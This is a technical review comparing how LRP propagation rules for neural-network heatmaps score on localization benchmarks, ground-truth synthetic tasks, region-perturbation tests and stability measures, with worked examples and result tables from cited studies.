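The choice of rule in the dense layers affects scores a great deal on Pascal VOC but little on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to the alpha-beta rule's poor separation of classes, which lowers the score when an image contains both a person and a horse, but not when the only labelled object is the right one. A test with one labelled object per image mostly cannot detect whether a heatmap depends on the class. This also explains why Guided Backprop does so well on ImageNet even though it hardly distinguishes between classes.

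Negative logits may explain part of uniform z-plus's deficit on Pascal VOC. A network that misses one of several objects may give that object's class a negative logit. Uniform z-plus then makes the whole map negative, which leaves no positive relevance to score. The composites avoid this sign reversal, but Kohlbrenner and colleagues don't report how often it occurred.

The choice of rule for the convolutional layers matters more on ImageNet than on Pascal VOC. Uniform LRP-0 is the best uniform rule on Pascal VOC but the worst on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to gradient shattering in the deeper network used for ImageNet, VGG-16, which has 21 layers to CaffeNet's 13 when pooling layers are counted. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth because the networks were also trained on different data. The datasets differ in the number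 of labels per image and in object size, with objects covering 55% of the image on average in ImageNet and 32% in Pascal VOC.

Object size also affects how much a higher score means. For boxes that cover at most a quarter of the image, the best composite puts 40% of the positive relevance inside the box on ImageNet and 31% on Pascal VOC. But in the blanking check, hiding such an object lowered the logit more than hiding the rest of the image. If relevance were proportional to these effects, more than half of it would be inside the box, so a higher score is probably an improvement for small objects. This argument is approximate, because blanking measures supporting and opposing evidence together, while the score counts only positive relevance. For large objects, there is no comparable reason to think that 0.71 is closer to the truth than 0.69.

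Arras and colleagues also question how much heatmaps for different classes should differ. An ordinary image classifier detects all the important features in an image and only combines them into class scores at the end, so similar maps for two classes may be correct. They consider it fairer to expect maps to single out one object if the network learned from images with several labels, as CaffeNet did. The large gain on Pascal VOC is therefore better evidence for the composites than the small gain on ImageNet.

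### What the flat rule changes

With an alpha of 1, the flat rule barely changes the weighted score on ImageNet, from 1.7044 to 1.7043, but lowers it on Pascal VOC from 2.664 to 2.598. The sizes of the first-layer filters can explain both results. VGG-16's filters are 3 pixels wide and spread relevance so little that hardly any crosses the edge of a box. CaffeNet's are 11 pixels wide, so more relevance crosses it.

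With an alpha of 2, the flat rule raises the score on both datasets, from 2.475 to 2.716 and from 1.797 to 1.902, probably because the score ignores negative relevance. Suppose the first hidden layer has 6 units of positive relevance inside the box, and 3 positive and 3 negative units outside it. The flat rule keeps the signs, so 6 of the 9 positive units at the pixels, or 67%, are inside the box. Alpha 2 with beta 1 turns each positive unit into +2 and −1, and each negative unit into −2 and +1. If nothing cancels, the box then contains 12 positive units, or 57% of the total, and 9 are outside it, including 3 that come from evidence against the class.

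The flat rule thus seems to help mainly by replacing alpha 2 in the first layer. These scores are no reason to add the flat rule to a composite that already uses z-plus in that layer.

### Grids instead of boxes

Tests with bounding boxes require annotated images, and other objects often lie outside the boxes. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* therefore used an existing alternative, a two-by-two grid of photographs from different classes. The score is the share of positive relevance that falls in the quarter showing the chosen class, so an evenly spread map scores 0.25. The test used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence when shown alone, to make it less likely that one photograph would contain evidence for another's class.

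The composite in this test had the same form as Zennit's EpsilonGammaBox preset. On VGG-19 and ResNet-152, pixel-level heatmaps localized objects poorly when gamma was 0.01 or less. They localized objects well when gamma was larger or when the z-plus rule replaced the gamma rule.

The paper's explanation also applies to bounding boxes. Rules that favour positive contributions largely preserve the sign of the relevance as it moves down the network. If the upper layers assign positive relevance to the correct quarter of the image and negative relevance to the others, the pixels end up with the same pattern. The heatmap then scores well mainly because relevance was already in the right place at the top of the convolutional layers. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the rules used in the convolutional layers represent them correctly, and the map may omit negative contributions there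 altogether.

Grids do not fully remove the objection about background either. If two quarters show different breeds of dog, features of one breed can raise the score for the other, so relevance outside the target breed's quarter may be correct.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applied the unweighted score of Kohlbrenner and colleagues to 565 ImageNet images from 50 classes, with two changes. It replaced the boxes with masks that follow the object's outline, because relevance on the background in a box's corners also raises the score. It also used the absolute value of the relevance, so negative relevance outside the object lowers the score.

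The composite had the same form as in the grid test, with gamma set to 0.25 for VGG-16 and 2 for ResNet-50. The table gives two values for the epsilon rule, one for the setting that localized best on a small validation set and one for the setting that did best when pixels were removed.

| Rules | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite of box, gamma and epsilon | 0.601 | 0.711 |
| Uniform epsilon | 0.613, 0.639 | 0.603, 0.637 |
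| Uniform alpha 2, beta 1 | 0.619 | 0.693 |

On ResNet-50, the composite clearly beats uniform epsilon and is slightly ahead of uniform alpha-beta. On VGG-16, the network for which the best-known composite was designed, it has no advantage. Uniform epsilon also placed the most relevant pixel on the object more often on that network, in 83% of images compared with 69% for the composite.

This does not directly contradict the 2020 results, because the composites and the scoring differ. The epsilon values on VGG-16 were 0.5 and 1, large enough to filter out noise, whereas the earlier uniform rule was practically LRP-0. The new score's use of absolute values may also matter. If a map has 60 units of positive relevance on a cat and 20 units of negative relevance on a dog beside it, the original score for "cat" is 100%, but the new one is 75%. The new score penalizes composites for showing evidence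 against the class, even though showing such evidence is one of the reasons for using them.

The choice of composite was also uncertain. *Playing the Network Backward* selected it from 30 gamma settings using only 50 validation images. A uniform gamma of 0.1 had scored lower than the composite on those images, but it scored slightly higher on the test images, 0.615 against 0.601.

Two localization scores can favour different methods even on the same images. *READ* (2026) compared its own method with MambaLRP, a version of LRP for a family of sequence-processing networks, on 300 video clips with boxes around hands and objects. MambaLRP's most relevant point fell inside a box more often, but the new method placed a larger share of its positive relevance inside the boxes. The results differed in this way for all three sizes of the network.

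Tuning for localization can make a heatmap worse in other ways. *Playing the Network Backward* adapted the alpha-beta rule for a vision transformer, an image network based on attention instead of convolution. The settings with the best localization raised the share of relevance on the object from 0.51 to 0.71. But they also made the heatmaps more than four times as sensitive to noise in the image, and removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the class score less than before. The paper acknowledges that such sharpening can remove evidence outside the object that the network used.

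## Tests where the right answer is known

Bounding-box scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows how much an ImageNet classifier relies on the background. Artificial tasks reduce this problem because researchers choose which inputs determine the correct answer. They then train a network until it rarely makes mistakes and check which propagation rule assigns relevance to those inputs.

An early example comes from climate science. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. From each map they calculated one number, which stands for the climate of some region:

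$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each $C_i$ is a piecewise linear function of the temperature at one point, and is zero when that temperature is normal for the season. Because the formula only adds these functions, the contribution of point $i$, compared with an ocean at normal temperature, is exactly $C_i(x_i)$. If the formula contained a product such as $x_1 x_2$, there would be no obvious way to divide it between the two points.

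The network could still compute its answer differently from the formula. Neighbouring parts of the ocean tend to be warm at the same time, so the network could partly use one point in place of the next. Mamalakis and colleagues consider the comparison fair only if the network reproduces the formula almost perfectly, so they generated far more data than real climate records contain.

### Questions about rendered scenes

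CLEVR-XAI, the best-known test of this kind for LRP, uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten balls, cubes and cylinders on a plain grey background. *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Osman, Arras and Samek, 2020) described an early version, and the full benchmark appeared in a journal in 2022. Its 39,761 simple questions are each about one object, for example what material a tiny cyan sphere is made of, and its 100,000 complex questions involve several objects. The software that creates the scenes and questions also produces masks showing which pixels belong to the objects needed for the answer.

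The network is a Relation Network. Four convolutional layers process the image, and the network then combines pairs of image positions with an encoding of the question. Dense layers then classify the result as one of 28 answers. The network answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the main scores are computed only on questions it answered correctly.

Two scores compare a heatmap with a mask. Relevance mass accuracy works like the unweighted bounding-box score, with the mask in place of the box. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the mask contains and measures what fraction of them lie inside it. For a mask of $K$ pixels,

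$$ \text{rank} = \frac{|\text{top } K \text{ pixels} \cap \text{mask}|}{K}.$$

If an object covers 400 pixels and 300 of the 400 highest-ranked pixels lie on it, the rank accuracy is 0.75. The target of a simple question covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels on average, so a map that spread relevance evenly would have an average mass accuracy of about 0.03.

Osman and colleagues tried epsilon in every layer, z-plus in every layer, and a composite with epsilon in the dense layers and z-plus in the convolutional and normalization layers. Uniform z-plus did best, with a mass accuracy of 0.80 and a rank accuracy of 0.69. They published no scores for the other two. Because their epsilon was only 0.001, the uniform epsilon maps were probably close to gradient times input, which scored 0.29 and 0.28.

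For the full benchmark, Arras and colleagues also tried special rules for the input layer. The best results came from using z-plus in the hidden layers and the box rule at the input.

| Questions and mask | Score | Z-plus with box at the input | Z-plus in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, target object | Mass | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Simple, target object | Rank | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Simple, all objects in the scene | Mass | 0.96 | 0.90 |
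| Simple, all objects in the scene | Rank | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Complex, objects the question singles out | Mass | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Complex, objects the question singles out | Rank | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The results for complex questions are a useful check because Arras and colleagues had chosen the rules using simple questions. The box rule has a small but consistent advantage on the objects that matter. The benchmark has no separate scores for w-squared, flat or fused normalization, so it doesn't help to choose between them. Pahde and colleagues later used the benchmark to measure the effect of canonization.

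A composite with epsilon in the last three layers did worse than using z-plus in every hidden layer, even with the box rule at the input. The two tied only on questions about colour. In the bounding-box test on Pascal VOC, by contrast, composites clearly beat uniform z-plus.

Gradient times input seems to score low largely because it compares the image with black, not just because of noise. The pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the grey background is far from zero and can receive a lot of relevance. Osman and colleagues also tested integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one. Its mass accuracy was 0.26 with a black reference image, about as bad as gradient times input, but 0.68 with the average colour of the dataset as the reference. Arras and colleagues likewise expect that centring the pixel values around zero would have helped gradient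 times input.

### How colour pooling changes the ranking

LRP gives each pixel three relevance values, one per colour channel, but the scores require a single value per pixel. Osman and colleagues compared six ways of pooling the three values. The choice of pooling method affected mass accuracy more than many changes of propagation rule would. The table shows three of the six methods, with LRP using z-plus in every layer.

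| Pooling of the three values | LRP, target object | LRP, all objects | Integrated gradients, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Sum of squares | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

When the mask covers all objects, LRP is slightly ahead of integrated gradients under five of the six methods, but clearly behind under the sixth, which squares the values. When the mask covers only the target object, LRP is ahead under all six.

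Squaring raises the scores because it gives weak relevance much less weight. Suppose 10 pixels on the object each have a relevance of 5 and 100 background pixels each have a relevance of 0.5. Half of the relevance is on the object, but after squaring, the object's share is 91%. The winning configuration's score of 0.85 also uses squares, so it does not mean that 85% of the relevance was on the right object. Rank accuracy is much less sensitive to pooling, and for LRP it ranged only from 0.67 to 0.69.

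All six methods also remove the sign of the relevance, either by making negative values positive or by setting them to zero. CLEVR-XAI therefore doesn't measure whether a rule correctly identifies evidence against an answer.

### Circles against squares

A simpler task shows how much the sign can matter. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, generated black-and-white images containing circular and square frames. The network had to decide which shape covered more pixels and was right more than 99% of the time. Compared with a blank image, every pixel of a square supports the answer "squares" and every pixel of a circle counts against it.

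They measured the correlation between each heatmap and this known answer. The figures below are for the individual images they present, and they report that the same rules did best and worst across many images.

| Rules | Correlation with the known answer |
|---|---|
| Composite: LRP-0 in dense layers, z-plus in convolutional layers | 0.8–0.9 |
| The same composite with flat in the lowest layers | About 0.7 |
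| LRP-0 in every layer | 0.5–0.6 |
| Z-plus in every layer | 0.1–0.2 |

Uniform z-plus, the best of Osman and colleagues' three configurations, came last here. It found all the frames but gave circles and squares the same sign. In one of the images, the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle 180, out of 4,225. A map that marked only these 450 pixels, all with the same positive value, would have a correlation of just 0.19, so the loss of sign can explain nearly all of the low score. If the 450 pixels were the mask in a CLEVR-XAI test, the same map would get a mass accuracy of 1, the maximum.

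The composite outperforms both uniform rules in this test, where the correct answer is known, unlike in the cat and dog picture. This fits the suggestion from that picture that LRP-0 separates the classes in the dense layers and z-plus reduces noise in the convolutional ones.

### Signals in a graph

Graph neural networks take their input from nodes connected by edges, and each layer mixes a node's values with those of its neighbours. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues planted four kinds of signal in artificial gene networks (*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, 2026). In the "hub" task, the signal is in a well-connected gene and its neighbours. In the "pathway" task, a whole group of connected genes is more active, and in the "cascade" task, activity increases along a chain of influence. In the "needle" task, the label depends on a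 single gene.

| Task and measure | Epsilon and gamma | Alpha-beta and z-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Hub, pathway and cascade: top-ranked node is a true one | 100% | About 60–64% |
| Hub, pathway and cascade: share of relevance on true nodes | 0.93–0.98 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Needle: top-ranked node is the true one | 27–33% | 27–33% |
| Needle: share of relevance on the true node | 0.17–0.23 | 0.17–0.23 |

(The ranges for the needle task cover all four rules.)

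Keeping negative contributions can help even when a score ignores signs, because positive and negative relevance can cancel on irrelevant nodes. Suppose two neurons each have a relevance of 1 and receive a contribution of +5 from a true node. Two irrelevant nodes contribute +1 and −1 to the first neuron, and −1 and +1 to the second. LRP-0 gives each irrelevant node +0.2 from one neuron and −0.2 from the other, so all the relevance ends up on the true node. Z-plus keeps only the positive contributions, so the irrelevant nodes together get 17% of the relevance. Higgins and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the more diffuse maps they found with z-plus.

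The size of epsilon's lead is less certain. In the paper's main comparison of explanation methods, epsilon placed 0.92 of the relevance on the true nodes in the hub task, but only 0.77 in the cascade task and 0.72 in the pathway task. The pathway score is not far above the best results for alpha-beta and z-plus.

The needle result is also weaker evidence against the rules than it looks, because the network in the comparison of LRP rules was only about 80% accurate on this task and may not have learned to rely on the right gene. In the main comparison, the network was perfectly accurate, and epsilon ranked the right gene first in 70% of cases. The plain gradient, without multiplication by the input, did so every time. The label depends on whether the gene's value is above or below zero, so a value close to zero can decide the answer and still get little relevance from a rule that multiplies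 by the input. This may explain some of epsilon's remaining errors.

### A forecast with known equations

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tests LRP on a regression network, which predicts quantities instead of classes. The network forecasts the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system a short time ahead. Because the system's equations are known, the researchers could calculate the exact derivative of each forecast value with respect to each starting value. They multiplied these derivatives by the starting values to get a reference for LRP that did not depend on the network.

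They compared epsilon in every layer with two variants that used gamma or z-plus in the second-to-last layer and epsilon elsewhere. The epsilon and gamma maps had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, while the z-plus maps reached only 0.68. Compared with the reference from the equations, epsilon and gamma also reproduced the size of the effects well, with correlations of at least 0.86, but z-plus did not.

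A single layer of z-plus was thus enough to change the explanation substantially. This matters when contributions oppose each other, as in one of the Lorenz equations, where the rate of change of $x$ is $10(y - x)$. When $x$ is 2 and $y$ is 3, $y$ contributes +30 and $x$ contributes −20. A rule that ignores negative contributions would assign the whole change of 10 to $y$ and hide the opposing effect of $x$. According to the study, weather often depends on such a balance, but z-plus may still suit questions about what drives an extreme event.

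However, the test's design favours epsilon and gamma. The reference is gradient times input calculated from the equations, and LRP-0 is the same quantity calculated from the network. If the network has learned the system well, rules close to LRP-0 are bound to match the reference. The researchers acknowledge that each of their references is a ground truth only for the family of methods it was built to match. The result shows that z-plus measures something different from epsilon, but not which of the two a forecaster should use.

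### Why different rules win

Part of the disagreement comes from what the network has to distinguish. In CLEVR-XAI, the question already identifies the object, and the network combines the question with the image before the dense layers. The target object therefore probably dominates the activations in those layers, whichever of the 28 answers is being explained. This means a z-plus map can highlight the right object even if the rule doesn't separate the answers in these layers. With circles and squares, no question identifies the object, and evidence for one of the two classes is evidence against the other, so the map fails if the rule doesn't separate the classes.

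For the same reason, CLEVR-XAI is a poor test of whether heatmaps depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues had found that uniform z-plus gives nearly the same map for every class. Arras and colleagues could not confirm that this harms explanations in their 12-layer network, and suggest that it may matter mainly in much deeper ones. But their scores compare the map for one answer with a mask, not with the map for another answer to the same question, so a map that depended on the question but not on the answer could score very well.

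In deeper networks, z-plus should be a better choice than LRP-0 for the convolutional layers, because LRP-0 becomes noisier as layers are added. LRP-0 was usable on the circles and squares, where the network had three convolutional and three dense layers. Mamalakis and colleagues also applied LRP-0 to a network with eight convolutional and two dense layers that counts atmospheric rivers (long bands of water vapour) on weather maps, and the resulting map was too noisy to support any conclusion. This network was only 62% accurate and used different data, so depth may not be the only cause of the noise.

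Recoding the input can reverse a ranking of the rules without changing the network's behaviour. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel in the circles-and-squares task and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. This left the predictions unchanged but gave the frames a value of 0 and the background a value of −1. The composite that had matched the known answer best now gave no relevance to the frames and highlighted their edges instead. Only the version with the flat rule was unaffected. It had scored lower in the original test because its map was coarser, and the other rules had benefited from a background that happened to be zero. They did not test the box rule, the other usual remedy for inputs of zero.

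A rule can also score low because of a flaw in the network. The Lorenz network explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data, yet its explanations agreed least with the equations in the stable regions, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong dependencies. A rule that accurately revealed those dependencies would get a low score.

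In a clear example from Arras and colleagues, the network was asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown", and LRP highlighted a small brown cylinder. The mass accuracy was zero, although the heatmap probably showed the cause of the mistake. Leaving out wrong answers removes such cases, but a correct answer can also rely on something outside the mask, such as a shadow that reveals an object's shape. To check this, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The mass accuracy of LRP rose only from 0.85 to 0.87, so shadows probably explain little of the relevance that fell outside the mask.

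## Tests that remove image regions or alter the input

No one knows the correct heatmap for a classifier trained on photographs, but one can still test a heatmap by replacing parts of the image and measuring how the network's class score changes.

Bach and colleagues first tested LRP this way by flipping single pixels in black-and-white images of digits. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs by replacing small patches, a procedure they called region perturbation.

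### Replacing patches in order of relevance

For one image, the full procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the image into patches and add up the relevance in each one.
2. Replace the patch with the highest relevance, for example by blurring it, and record the new class score.
3. Continue with the next highest patch, and so on. The recorded scores form the most-relevant-first curve.
4. Start again from the original image and replace the patches in the opposite order, which gives the least-relevant-first curve.

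If the heatmap ranks the patches well, the most-relevant-first curve drops quickly and the least-relevant-first curve stays high until the last few patches. Two numbers summarize the curves. Let $f_k$ be the class score after $k$ of $L$ replacements. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in the most-relevant-first order, and the area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) is the average gap between the two orders:

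$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f_0 - f_k^{\text{most}} \right), \qquad \text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f_k^{\text{least}} - f_k^{\text{most}} \right).$$

Higher is better for both. Some papers report the area under the most-relevant-first curve instead, for which lower is better.

Suppose four patches contribute 6, 3, 1 and 0 to a score of 10, and replacing a patch removes exactly its contribution. A heatmap with the correct ranking gives these scores:

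| Patches replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Least relevant first | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The curves average 3 and 7, so the AOPC is 7 and the ABPC is the difference, 4. The reverse ranking would have an ABPC of −4, and random rankings have an ABPC of 0 on average.

Samek and colleagues used the AOPC on three sets of 5,040 photographs. They replaced 100 patches of 9 × 9 pixels, about 16% of each image, with random colours, and repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. The epsilon and alpha-beta rules both did better than two older methods, gradient-based sensitivity and deconvolution. Epsilon did slightly better than alpha-beta with alpha 2 and beta 1, but the researchers had tuned neither rule and expected the two to perform similarly after tuning. Other researchers have since tuned the rules to improve their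 perturbation scores.

The scores also depend on the network and the images. When Samek and colleagues tracked one network through training, the AOPC rose along with the network's accuracy. The explanation methods beat random rankings by less on cluttered scenes than on pictures of objects, because such scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. A perturbation score is therefore useful for comparing rules on the same network and images, but means little on its own.

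### What replaces a patch

No replacement reliably removes all the information in a region. Painting patches black has no effect on a black cat, so a heatmap that correctly highlights the cat would score badly. Blurring destroys texture but keeps the average colour, so it understates the importance of regions that the network recognizes by colour. A rule that highlights black fur may therefore score higher than one that highlights blue sky when the test blurs patches, but lower when it paints them black.

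Replacing part of an image can also add features that were not in the photograph. A black square, for example, adds sharp edges, and the network was not trained on images with such squares. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this one of the most serious flaws of flipping single pixels. It argues that the score falls partly because the removed pixels carried information and partly because isolated replaced pixels make the image unlike anything in the training data. A speckled heatmap may score better because of this second effect, since its top pixels are scattered over the image.

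*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) therefore fills the gaps by inpainting, which continues the surrounding image into the removed area. Even then, removing areas in the order given by integrated gradients lowered the score fastest at first but had little further effect later. The review interprets the early drop as an adversarial effect, in which small changes fool the network without removing what it recognized. It reports no such problem for LRP. Summarizing each curve only by the area under it can hide this kind of difference.

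The ABPC corrects for damage that lowers the score by the same amount wherever a patch is replaced, because such damage would lower both curves equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. It can't correct for damage that depends on which patches are missing together.

### Uniform rules on VGG-16 and a newer network

In November 2026, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* compared several rules on VGG-16, each applied to the whole network. For the perturbation test, the researchers blurred 16 × 16 pixel patches in both orders on 200 photographs from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily recognized classes. They also measured the share of absolute relevance that fell on the animal in 200 pet photographs. For 50 Imagenette photographs, they made a second heatmap for the class with the second-highest score and calculated the rank correlation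 between the two heatmaps. A correlation of 1 means both heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order.

| Rule | ABPC | Relevance on the animal | Correlation with second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| Z-plus | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Activity-weighted | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn, positive contributions | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
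| Sinkhorn, both signs | 0.427 | 0.820 | 1.00 |
| Random map | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

The last three rules are new. The activity-weighted rule divides a neuron's activation by the largest activation in its layer and gives that share of the relevance to the neuron's positive contributions. The negative contributions get the rest, also with a positive sign. The two Sinkhorn rules repeatedly adjust all layers together until the relevance flow is as close as possible to a reference flow while conserving the total. They take 22 and 93 seconds per image, while the other rules take less than 0.3 seconds.

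Z-plus and alpha 2 with beta 1 tie for first place, with no clear difference between them in an image-by-image comparison. LRP-0 scores only slightly better than the random map. Half of its relevance is negative and the sign alternates from pixel to pixel, so most of the relevance in a patch cancels. If the pixels of one patch hold +50 and −49 units, the patch counts as +1, and the ranking depends on these small remainders. LRP-0 also leaves 92% of the logit with the biases, compared with 16% for z-plus. The gradient may still be correct despite LRP-0's low score, because it describes the effect of a tiny change to the image and blurring a patch is a large change.

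LRP-0 did much better on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network that has skip connections and replaces the ReLU with a smooth function that lets small negative values through. Its ABPC there was 0.216, the same as for a modified version of z-plus, so the large gap between the two rules on VGG-16 is not a general result. The researchers had to modify z-plus because the ordinary rule lost 45% of the logit at skip connections where both paths were negative. LRP-0 no longer equals gradient times input on this network, and gradient times input scored only 0.063. The activity-weighted rule did best, with 0.249.

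None of these settings is a composite, so the comparison cannot show whether LRP-0 or epsilon in the dense layers would improve the scores.

In some cases the choice of rule makes little difference. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) applies LRP to transformers that analyse gene activity in single cells, and reports that its relevance measures were robust to the choice of LRP rules. Two sets of rules had similar perturbation scores, 1.20 and 1.28 on one network and 1.09 and 0.95 on another, while gradient times input scored below zero on both.

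### High scores for maps that ignore the class

Every rule in the VGG-16 comparison except LRP-0 ranked the pixels almost identically for the two highest-scoring classes, much as uniform z-plus did in earlier tests by Sixt and colleagues. The maps still score well on the perturbation test because, according to the 2026 study, it rewards maps that cover the object.

The earlier example with four patches shows why. Suppose the object fills the patches that contribute 6 and 3, and a heatmap ranks both above the background but otherwise orders the patches at random. Its ABPC averages 3.2, or 80% of the maximum. Now suppose the same patches contribute 3, 6, 1 and 0 to a similar class, as the towers and walls of a castle might for "castle" and "monastery". A copy of the first class's heatmap still gets an ABPC of 2.8 for the second class, or 70% of the maximum.

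The result for the activity-weighted rule also suggests that the test mainly checks where relevance is located. When a neuron's activation is a tenth of the largest in its layer, this rule assigns 90% of the neuron's relevance to contributions that lowered the activation, and counts them as support. Yet the rule scores only 0.012 less than z-plus. Contributions that raise and lower a neuron's activation often come from the same small area, and a test with patches of 256 pixels can hardly separate them.

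Pictures with two objects would be a stricter test. Suppose a picture has four patches, showing a dog, a cat, grass and sky, which contribute 8, −3, 1 and 0 to the dog logit. For the cat logit, the contributions of the dog and the cat are swapped. The correct ranking for either class has an ABPC of 6.8. Using the ranking dog, cat, grass, sky for both classes gives 4.0 for the dog but −0.4 for the cat, which is worse than random. The VGG-16 comparison could not reveal such a failure because it covered only the predicted class, on photographs that mostly show one kind of object.

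The correlations between classes use absolute relevance, so they would not detect a heatmap that kept its pattern but reversed its signs. LRP-0's lower correlation may come partly from noise that differs between the two maps, so it is weak evidence that LRP-0 separates the classes well.

### Noise, stability and faithfulness

A heatmap is clean if it has little erratic variation between neighbouring pixels, stable if nearly identical inputs produce similar heatmaps, and faithful if it shows what the network used. Papers often treat these properties as the same thing, but a smooth heatmap that never changed would be clean and stable without being faithful. A simple linear model might have weights that alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, and a heatmap of its exact contributions would look noisy but be stable and faithful. If a small change to the image really changes how a network reaches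 its output, a faithful heatmap has to change too.

The studies measured different combinations of these properties:

| Study | Noise | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues (2015) | File size and entropy of the heatmap | No | Randomly coloured patches |
| *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* | Only indirectly, through the share of negative relevance | Tiny random changes to the image | Blurred patches |
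| *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, averaging experiment | No | Colour changes and strong noise | No |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | No | No | Altered input genes |

Samek and colleagues used file size to measure how noisy heatmaps are, because erratic images compress poorly. On ImageNet photographs, LRP heatmaps averaged 13 kilobytes as JPEG files, and gradient-based heatmaps averaged 22. File size doesn't measure a heatmap's quality, since a blank heatmap would have the smallest file.

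The stability test on VGG-16 added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. This barely changed the logit, but it typically switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs on or off and changed which input was largest in 2,785 max-pooling blocks. The LRP-0 heatmaps changed by 1.5%, while those for z-plus, alpha 2 with beta 1 and the activity-weighted rule changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. The larger change for LRP-0 is consistent with its relevance jumping when a ReLU switches. A change in which input is largest in a max-pooling block can move relevance under any of the rules.

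### Averages over altered copies of an image

A common way to reduce noise is to alter an image many times, make a heatmap for each copy and average them. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* studies how many copies this takes. Its starting point is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If a pixel's relevance always lies in a range of width $w$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average over $m$ independent copies differs from its long-run value by at most

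$$w \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as many copies, and a range ten times as wide takes a hundred times as many. The paper therefore proves limits on $w$ for a network with $n$ layers, starting from a relevance of 1 at the output:

| Rule | Limit on the width | Value for 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Z-plus (beta 0) | $1$ | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, beta above 0 | $2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}$ | 3.2 billion for beta 1 |
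| Gamma of at least 4 | $2^{n-1} b^{n-1} \left( b + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\gamma}-1} \right)$, with $b = \frac{1+\gamma}{1+\gamma-\sqrt{\gamma}}$ | 190,000 for gamma 100 |

The limit for gamma holds only if every neuron's negative contributions total less than $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times its positive ones (ten times when gamma is 100).

The corresponding limit for gradients grows with the weights because it is a product of their sizes in all layers. The limits for z-plus and alpha-beta do not contain the weights, which the paper presents as its main theoretical finding, but only the z-plus limit is tight enough to be useful. For beta 1, an amplification of 3 in each of 16 layers gives a smaller limit of 43 million, and neither number is very informative about real heatmaps.

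The experiments used the first 1,000 validation images of ImageNet and three networks: EfficientNet-V2-S, ResNet-50 and Swin-V2-Tiny, a vision transformer. For each image, the researchers made two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies, either by changing brightness, contrast, saturation and hue or by adding random noise with a variance of 1. They then averaged the heatmaps in each set and measured the distance between the two averages. A small distance means that more copies would barely change the average.

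Without rescaling, the distances for gradients and gradient times input were about 50 to 78,000 times those for LRP. These ratios mostly reflect the heatmaps' scale, since multiplying a heatmap by 1,000 also multiplies the distance by 1,000. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison after scaling each average to the same size. The table gives the median distance for gradient times input divided by the median distance for each LRP rule, with 25 noisy copies. A ratio above 1 means the LRP average was more stable.

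| Network | Beta 0 (z-plus) | Beta 1 | Gamma 1,000 | Gamma 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 6.5 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 6.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If distances shrink with the square root of the number of copies, a ratio of 5.4 means gradient times input needs about 29 times as many copies as z-plus. Beta 1 does worse than beta 0 on all three networks, as expected from its higher amplification. With colour changes instead of noise, the ratios for beta 0 fall to between 2.3 and 3.0. Beta 1 then has almost no advantage, with ratios from 0.9 to 1.3.

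The gamma values of 100 and 1,000 are far above the 0.25 used in common presets. On the two convolutional networks, values this large make the gamma rule almost identical to z-plus, so these results do not support a gamma of 0.25.

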